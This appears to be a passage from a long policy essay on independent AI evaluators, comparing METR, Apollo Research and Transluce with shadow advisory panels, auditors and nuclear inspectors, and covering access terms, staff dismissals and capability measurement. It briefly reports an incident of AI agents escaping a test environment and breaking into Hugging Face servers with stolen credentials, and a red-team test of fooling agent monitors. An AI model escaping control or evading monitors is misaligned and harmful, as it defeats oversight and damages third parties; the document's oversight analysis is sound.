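The air-pollution panel worked from the EPA's own draft documents. Similarly, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a document that Anthropic had written about the dangers of its own models. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Unlike the EPA, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

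The air-pollution panel got its question from the Clean Air Act, but an evaluator has no question set by someone other than the lab. The nearest equivalent is usually the lab's frontier safety policy, which the lab writes and can rewrite. An evaluator can report that a lab has met its own standard while believing that the standard is too low.

One partial remedy is to settle the question before the evaluation starts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A lab might claim that its monitoring would catch a model that was secretly working against the lab. Settling the claim in advance would make it harder for either side to change the question after an awkward result, although the lab would still have a large say in what it claimed.

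The AI Futures Project inherited no official remit. It chose its own questions and built its own forecasting models, so readers can't compare its work with an official version as they could compare two recommendations for the same pollutant. AVERI wants to create a system of audits that governments have not yet built, rather than continue work that a minister has stopped.

### Whether anyone has to answer

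The EPA must explain any departure from its official committee's advice, but it has no such duty towards a rival panel. When it proposes a new limit, however, it must respond to significant public comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. The dismissed scientists' arguments could enter the official record through these comments, as they did when health organisations cited the panel's letter.

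A lab that decides to release a model has no general duty of this kind to an evaluator. It can accept a finding, dispute it or say nothing. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions about development. An evaluator can publish findings to try to make the lab respond, since customers, journalists and legislators may then ask questions, but this works only for findings it is free to publish.

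The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects to leaving the matter to the companies at all. When Amodei proposed slowing AI development, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a company may easily make a voluntary promise and then find it very hard to keep a year later, when a rival is about to overtake it.

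Forecasters and policy institutes mostly address governments, so they can sometimes use the same route as the air-pollution scientists. If an agency proposes a binding rule on AI, they can submit evidence and expect a reply. Without a proposed rule, they can still write to a minister, but they have no more reason to expect a reply than anyone else.

### Who pays

No polluter paid for the air-pollution panel, and Nutt's committee started with a donor's money. METR likewise refuses payment from labs for its evaluations. In a hostile but detailed critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR accepts free access to the labs' models, and access is the main thing the labs sell. Forecasters and policy institutes can also take money from people with a stake in the labs, so nonprofit status alone doesn't show that any of these institutions is independent.

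Labs can also put pressure on evaluators they have never paid, because ending an evaluator's access would threaten its work. Forecasters that use public data and policy institutes that don't carry out audits are much less exposed to this. Anthropic's criteria cover both kinds of pressure by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that works inside a lab will struggle to meet the operational requirement, because it needs the lab's systems to do its job.

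### Hard cases

Anthropic is a lab, but it fits part of the pattern closely. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021, and it publishes a lot about the risks of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a plan to improve the whole industry by example, with rivals copying Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that the plan works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. A similar case in air pollution would be an EPA adviser who left to build a cleaner power station. The station might do more good than any letter to the agency, but its owner would not be a neutral judge of other power stations.

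Leopold Aschenbrenner is harder to classify. OpenAI dismissed him from its safety research staff in April 2024 for what it considered a leak, though he says he had only sought outside comments on a planning document that contained nothing sensitive. He is therefore more like a dismissed adviser than the founders who resigned are. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He then started an investment fund of the same name.

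The fund gives him a reason to forecast accurately, since bad forecasts will lose money. It also gives him a reason to keep his best ideas to himself until he has bought, and then to want other investors to agree with him. The essay belongs with the forecasts of former insiders, and readers can judge it by the same tests. The fund is outside the category because its purpose is to earn a return.

Apollo Research and Transluce do work much like METR's, but their founders have different backgrounds. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, came from academic machine learning and AI forecasting rather than a frontier lab. Transluce's founders are Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had earlier spent time at OpenAI, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT. On a strict reading, Steinhardt's time at OpenAI might qualify Transluce as an outside institution, but that seems misleading because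 the organisation's roots are mainly academic.

These two evaluators show that good testing doesn't require a founder who worked at a lab. They also face the same obstacles as METR. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is developing it or using it internally. An evaluator can examine those earlier stages only as far as the lab now allows, regardless of what its founder saw while working at a lab.

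Joe Benton and Josh Engels left labs without founding an institution. Benton announced in September 2026 that he had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he complains that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. The Hindustan Times reported in *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) that Engels had recently left Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence safety team. He too joined METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026).

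Their moves don't change who founded METR, but they make it more like a shadow body in one respect, because its staff now includes people with very recent experience inside the companies it assesses. The air-pollution scientists regrouped and brought a whole panel's expertise with them. Lab staff have tended to leave one at a time, and they can join an existing evaluator instead of raising money and negotiating access from scratch.

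Government institutes are the closest equivalent to an official body. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It employs its own technical staff, some from frontier labs, and tests models for dangerous abilities, so it is more like a public laboratory than a panel of part-time advisers. Ministers created it without a statute giving it a general right to inspect models, so it has relied on the labs' cooperation, as METR does.

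Another candidate is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of published research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments. Its form is closer to that of an official advisory body, but it reviews the literature and doesn't test unreleased models. METR's evaluation work began in 2022, before either project existed, so METR can't have started as a replacement for them. If a government closed its institute and the testers continued their work outside government, they would be a shadow advisory body in the full sense.

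### Auditors, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors

The shadow panel may not be the best model for an evaluator that works inside a lab. Financial auditors, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors also judge powerful organisations from close up, and in the United States each can rely on legal powers that the AI institutions lack.

| Role in the United States | Basis for access | What can follow from a bad finding | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
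|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a listed company | Securities law requires an independent audit and forbids managers to mislead the auditor | The auditor can withhold a clean opinion; serious uncorrected illegality must reach the regulator | The company | The public sees the opinion |
| Bank supervisor | Banking law gives examiners access to a bank's records | Regulators can issue orders, impose fines and remove managers | Mostly fees on banks, or the regulator's own income | Mainly the regulator and the bank |
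| Resident nuclear inspector | Federal regulations guarantee access to the plant | The regulator can impose fines, order a shutdown or suspend a licence | Mostly fees on licence holders | The public sees most reports |
| Embedded evaluator at a lab | An agreement with the lab | The evaluator can publish, within the agreed terms | Donors or the lab | The public, after any redactions |

The auditor comparison is the best argument against treating payment as decisive. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and investors still rely on the audits, partly because of legal safeguards. Many of those safeguards followed the scandal at the energy company Enron. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and slightly more for other services, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other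 services an auditor may sell to a client and creating a board to inspect audit firms.

Anthropic has adopted the payment arrangement before those safeguards exist. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside it, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. An AI evaluator must often defend the standard as well as the finding, whereas an accountant can cite the rule a company broke from a detailed rulebook.

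Amodei prefers the comparison with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He uses it to explain how outsiders could verify that a lab was keeping its promises. It is helpful for that purpose, because someone present every day can notice things that a company would leave out of a report. Gyges finds the comparison deeply misleading, because bank supervisors act for the government, while Anthropic can simply remove METR. He also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company of thousands.

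Gyges is right about the legal difference, but he exaggerates the supervisors' powers when he writes that they send bankers to prison, which only courts can do. He also accuses Amodei of a malicious lie, but in his essay Amodei openly presents Anthropic's step as voluntary and asks governments to require the same of other labs.

Banking also shows that legal powers are of little use if supervisors hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Close contact with banks can contribute to this hesitation. A 2009 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who work inside an AI lab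 face the same temptation to defer, and they also have to worry that the lab can end their access.

Nuclear inspection is the closest match for the daily work. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants. Its rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identification and safety checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The labs' promise of employee-like access is very similar, but a plant operator that refused entry to an inspector would break federal rules, while a lab that refused an evaluator would at most break an agreement.

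The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the labs' new arrangements draw on this model. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he questions whether the evaluators are independent enough for the role, given how freely people move between them, the labs and the charities that fund them. His test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust them. Public appointment would make a public authority responsible for choosing the inspectors and enforcing rules about their conflicts of interest, though some of these ties would remain because regulators also hire from industry.

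Nuclear inspectors also have decades of operating experience and detailed technical rules, and a plant needs a licence to run. Evaluators are still working out what a safe lab looks like, and their findings do not put a comparable licence at risk. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation covering testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. A law could give evaluators a right to enter labs instead of needing an invitation. It would also have to specify who chooses the evaluators and what a lab must do when they find something wrong.

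## What former staff know, and what labs let outside evaluators see

Until a law gives evaluators a right of entry, an outside institution can learn what happens inside a frontier lab either by employing people who used to work there or by persuading the lab to admit the institution's staff. Former employees' knowledge doesn't depend on the lab granting access, but some of it soon goes out of date, and they may not be free to share the rest.

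### Facts, habits and contacts

What former staff know about particular models and plans goes out of date within months, as the company releases those models, abandons them or trains better ones. Beth Barnes left OpenAI before it released GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo left five months before it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Neither can say much from memory about the models OpenAI is training now.

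Knowledge of how a lab makes decisions lasts longer than knowledge of its models, because people and incentives usually change more slowly than models do. Former employees know who can delay a launch, how a worrying test result reaches the executives, and which promises the company takes seriously. This knowledge is most useful for forecasting and policy work. Kokotajlo's scenarios rely on judgments about how a lab's leaders would behave under pressure, and Miles Brundage's audit proposals rely on judgments about what a company might try to hide.

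This understanding can also go out of date, and outsiders may not notice. Barnes knew OpenAI as a much smaller company. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, sent a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that conduct the company had considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. If they are right, even a colleague who left that summer would have misjudged what staff could do without risking dismissal.

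A former employee's account of a company's culture is hard to check because it rests on one person's experience, often in one team. People who resign in protest may also remember the worst of it. Similar accounts from people who left at different times and for different reasons are better evidence.

Contacts are former colleagues who still work at the lab. They can tell an outsider that a published figure omits something, or that a question rests on a misunderstanding. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges presents these ties as a conflict of interest. They also provide fresh information, but it is hard to publish, because contacts have a duty of confidentiality and might lose their jobs if an evaluator published what they said.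 Contacts are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for supporting an institution's findings.

### What former employees are free to say

Labs require employees to keep company information secret, even after they leave. This duty prevents a former employee from publishing an unreleased model's test results, but not from criticising the company in general terms or using the skills they learned there.

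OpenAI used to restrict criticism as well. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Equity was a large part of pay at OpenAI, so a single critical remark could cost a former employee a great deal of money.

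Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024, though he believed this would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company dropped the clause from its exit papers, released most former employees from it, and promised not to cancel equity if someone refused to sign.

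The episode shows that a former OpenAI employee who said nothing critical before the summer of 2024 may have been content or may have been protecting their savings. Kokotajlo expected to lose a lot of money in exchange for the freedom to criticise. That is good evidence that he was sincere about the dangers, but it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked the labs not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks the employees worried about were not yet regulated.

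California has since filled part of this gap. The whistleblower provisions of its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to certain kinds of incident, such as a model evading its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

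A lab may not use a contract to forbid such reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who reports a problem monthly updates on the investigation.

The act protects a safety researcher who takes a well-founded fear to the attorney general, but not one who takes it to an outside institution such as METR or a newspaper. It also gives little protection to an engineer whose job is unrelated to risk, although California's general law still protects reports of illegal conduct.

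OpenAI's policy has a similar limit. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, so an employee who distrusts management has reason to hesitate. The policy does prohibit retaliation and recognise employees' right to report to government agencies, including the attorney general's office. In April 2024, OpenAI also added a service that lets staff raise concerns anonymously by phone or online at any hour.

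AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns insiders that reporting internally may increase their risk. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who first reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The warning is sensible, but the figure supports it only weakly. If nearly all whistleblowers report internally first, they will make up nearly all retaliation cases even if going straight to a regulator is just as risky.

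### Replacing memory with access

An evaluator can negotiate with a lab for new information to replace knowledge that is going out of date. In return, the institution and its founder both take on a new duty of confidentiality.

METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. When a lab gives METR access to an unreleased model, staff give the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation may see its output. METR warns staff against betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside information. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because a few such denials would reveal by elimination what it does have.

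METR's staff may not use non-public information to comment on labs, and they practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. These precautions make labs more willing to share secrets, but they also mean that outsiders cannot tell from METR's silence about a model whether METR has seen it or found it worrying.

For several years this access mostly meant testing a model shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the arrangement and prints excerpts from the contracts. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and received early versions of a model, sometimes with its safeguards removed. Some could read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI checked their publications for confidential information and factual accuracy before approving them. It offered to compensate all testers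 with money or free use of its models, and some declined.

The contract excerpts are stricter than the post that contains them. They treat everything an unreleased model writes as confidential, along with anything a tester learns by using it. They also make the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for information that is not a trade secret, but by then the model would usually be obsolete.

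Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what it could disclose. The exercise assessed companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals instead of being tied to product launches.

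A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for serious misbehaviour, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The researcher played a misbehaving model and tried to disable or fool the monitors. Even a recent former employee could not have done this from memory, because the test depended on the systems Anthropic was running at the time.

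The case for giving evaluators more access grew stronger in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Apollo Research cited the break-in as a problem that tests of a finished model could not have caught. It added that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every place where it uses the model. An evaluator can assess those procedures only by examining the company, and Apollo Research concluded that this required access equivalent to an employee's.

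Apollo Research hopes to do this kind of work, so it benefits if labs accept the argument. The argument is still sound, because no test of a finished model can show whether the company switched off a monitor two months earlier.

### From Amodei's essay to OpenAI's pilot

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the pledge on 12 September.

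Altman responded publicly that day, calling employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" (quoted in Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers). Journalists and OpenAI's own safety staff took this as a commitment to do the same. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord, which contains a looser pledge to work with outside evaluators.

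Anthropic admitted a team from METR, a third-party evaluator, in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six evaluators had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reported that they have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and had begun discussions with Hugging Face.

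Using the company's own risk team as the benchmark mattered because an ordinary employee at a large lab may see very little of its most sensitive safety work, so an evaluator could have "employee-like" access and still learn little of use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) soon disputed part of Anthropic's assessment of its own models, drawing on a private version of the risk report and much other data that the company had shared.

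On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. It is looking for this in training, in safety tests and in the company's daily use of its models.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It wants to find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
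- Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

Unlike the other three agreements, Goodfire's is mainly meant to produce findings for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who publishes as thezvi, wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other agreements do.

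### The terms line by line

The terms have improved since 2025, most clearly in what evaluators may say about the restrictions on them.

| | OpenAI's testing contracts, 2025 | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually the weeks before a release | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
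| What the evaluator sees | Early versions of a model, with some extra information where a test needs it | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and some staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and records |
| Control over publication | OpenAI must approve in writing | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
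| Describing the limits | The contract's terms are confidential | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo Research can explain its conditions and the effect of redactions | Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

Six weeks is enough time for an outside team to review a set of tests, but not to see how a company behaves when a bad result threatens a launch, unless a launch falls within those weeks. A team with no end date can watch several launches, though it also has more time to become friendly with the company's staff.

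OpenAI reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns for a company with valuable secrets, but a lab could use the same power to keep out a tough investigator, and readers might never learn of it.

**Models covered.** Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the most restrictive term. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about any such model. If an internal model deceived its testers and the released models did not, the public report could describe only the released ones. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company, but other labs, legislators and the public would have to rely on the committee.

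METR's agreement covers a single training run, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, using saved versions of the model from different stages of training. This access is narrower than what METR has at Anthropic, though a company's largest run is a good choice if evaluators may examine only one.

Like METR, Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it uses computing power, devices and desks that OpenAI supplies. This arrangement removes the most obvious financial pressure and leaves the evaluators dependent on the labs for equipment.

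Apollo Research can interview employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. To publish something it learned from an employee, Apollo Research must establish the fact independently or obtain an attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week. Apollo Research could report this if it found the gap in the records or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could say that it had asked for an attestation and not received one.

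This rule protects the company against gossip, since an engineer may be mistaken about another team's work. It also helps evaluators by making them find documents. But it hurts employees who want to speak in confidence, because a request for confirmation may make it easy to guess who talked.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both keep information out of a report. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful, but an unfavourable finding may also contain confidential details, and OpenAI can then object to those. Anthropic's right covers any non-public information. Its October assessment showed that a public report can lack most of the best evidence even when evaluators have broad access.

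Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator who says the risk is low is making a contested scientific judgement, and other scientists can challenge it only if they can see the evidence.

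This argument is hard to answer when redactions remove the reasons for a conclusion. Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is a better reason to withhold training methods than safety test results.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for evaluators' right to describe the limits of their evaluation, and regards it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will give more than a general warning and report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A lab that refuses an important request will know that the refusal may be published. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, so that readers can compare them with those of other evaluations.

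Transluce first takes a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can raise a concern with the committee directly. The committee oversees OpenAI's safety work and can act without waiting for the executives, so it can do more than receive complaints. But it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, and an evaluator has no court or regulator to appeal to if the committee sides with the company.

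### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics objected to the pilot within two days. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Huo that the evaluators had very narrow remits and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Von Arx also complained that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Outsiders who can read those discussions may learn of a problem that nobody thought to put in a formal document.

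OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that mattered most.

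Ahmad's defence is partly convincing. A team with a precise question and the right records may learn more in six weeks than a team with staff access but no clear question. No law required OpenAI to admit outside evaluators, and METR's access to a frontier training run would have been remarkable a year earlier, when OpenAI's contracts made all output from an unreleased model confidential.

But Altman had endorsed employee-like access, and the pilot does not provide it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its judgement carries more weight than the critics' because it negotiated the agreement and would benefit from making the access sound impressive. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's words. The pilot plausibly meets the Accord's much lower standard. If OpenAI follows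 it in 2027 with the broader access it has discussed with Transluce, September's promise will look premature rather than empty.

Anthropic has come closer, although METR's employee-like access there does not bring a matching freedom to publish what its team sees.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, between Altman's promise and the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had come from Anthropic and had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research.

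OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company was no more specific, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

The researchers described each case in more detail. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The company's policies for such an investigation were still being written at the time, according to the letter, and he had tried to follow them as they stood. Executives and board members knew that Balesni had been seeking an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to humans. He said that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents,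 and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang, by contrast, had received access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information for a press article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

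These accounts don't establish who was right. The researchers are describing their own conduct, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or inviting a lawsuit. The two versions are also partly compatible, since a company can welcome its staff's contact with METR and still object to someone sharing a particular document. Only the cases of Korbak and Balesni directly concern contact with outsiders.

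They still matter to an employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question because, even if OpenAI acted fairly, a colleague whose job was to talk to METR lost that job, apparently over how he did it, and nobody has explained publicly what was allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside organisations. November's list of approved employees helps somewhat, because the people on it at least know that they may talk.

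Leopold Aschenbrenner's case had raised the same problem in 2024. By his account, OpenAI objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders, including a think tank, as well as to the alleged leak. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz concluded that the leak allegation was a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete. He also reported Aschenbrenner's claim that dozens of former colleagues considered such conversations normal. Mowshowitz's judgement, too, relies heavily on the dismissed employee's account.

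Public criticism seems safer for employees than private contact with evaluators. OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that 394 of its employees signed. The signatories stated their opinions publicly and disclosed no secrets. An evaluator more often needs a specific, confidential fact about a model or a decision, and employees take a greater risk when they supply one.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the pilot's narrow terms partly confirmed the second fear. Korbak has continued to argue for more access since leaving. In November he called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly, and said auditors needed real employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job.

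By early December the three had not publicly announced an organisation of their own. They resemble the dismissed members of an official panel more closely than METR's or AVERI's founders do, but reconvening would not let them finish the work, because the records they used are still inside OpenAI.

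## What METR found inside the labs, and what the labs did next

Among institutions founded by former lab staff, METR has had the most access to frontier labs and has published the most about what it saw there. Its record is therefore the best evidence of how labs respond to unwelcome findings from outsiders. Labs have usually read METR's work and have often answered it, but they have changed their conduct less often. No law has yet required a lab to act on a METR finding.

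### Safeguards tied to measured capability

METR's most influential work so far is its proposal for "responsible scaling policies." It published a description of them in September 2023, while it was still ARC Evals, and explained why it found them promising, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts. Nobody knew when a model would first be able to help someone make a biological weapon, so any fixed timetable for safeguards was likely to be too early or too late. METR proposed that a company say in advance which abilities would be dangerous, test for them regularly, and have stronger protections ready before a model reached them. If the protections weren't ready, the company should stop building more capable models until they were.

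If tests showed that a model gave a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, a company with such a policy might have to protect the model against theft, and show that users couldn't easily bypass its safeguards, before training a stronger one.

People who disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive could still agree on this. An executive who thought the danger was decades away gave up little by signing, which helps explain why so many companies signed. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with published policies included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI as well as the three best-known labs. The companies had acted on outside advice, the third of the four grades of uptake, but most of the burden would come later.

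In February 2026 Anthropic, which had adopted the first of these policies, dropped its central promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. According to TIME, which broke the story, the company now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

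That argument has some force, but Anthropic could just as easily have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told TIME that the change was understandable but also a bad sign, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Anthropic could change its policy without anyone's consent, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency had to ask a court for permission to abandon its soot limit, and was refused.

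Although the new policy promised less about what Anthropic would do, it committed the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Much of METR's later work at Anthropic consists of reviewing these reports.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A policy that depends on how capable a model is needs a good way to measure capability. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Most AI tests instead give a percentage of correct answers, which is hard to relate to real work and stops being useful once models get nearly everything right.

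For the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that took from seconds to many hours. They gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded how often each model succeeded. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results and defined the model's time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

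The following figures are for an invented model:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |

The odds fall by a factor of three each time the task becomes four times as long. A curve that fits these points is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon (here 4 hours), and k sets how steeply success falls (here about 0.79). The model's 50% horizon is 4 hours. Putting 80% into the same formula gives a horizon of only about 42 minutes.

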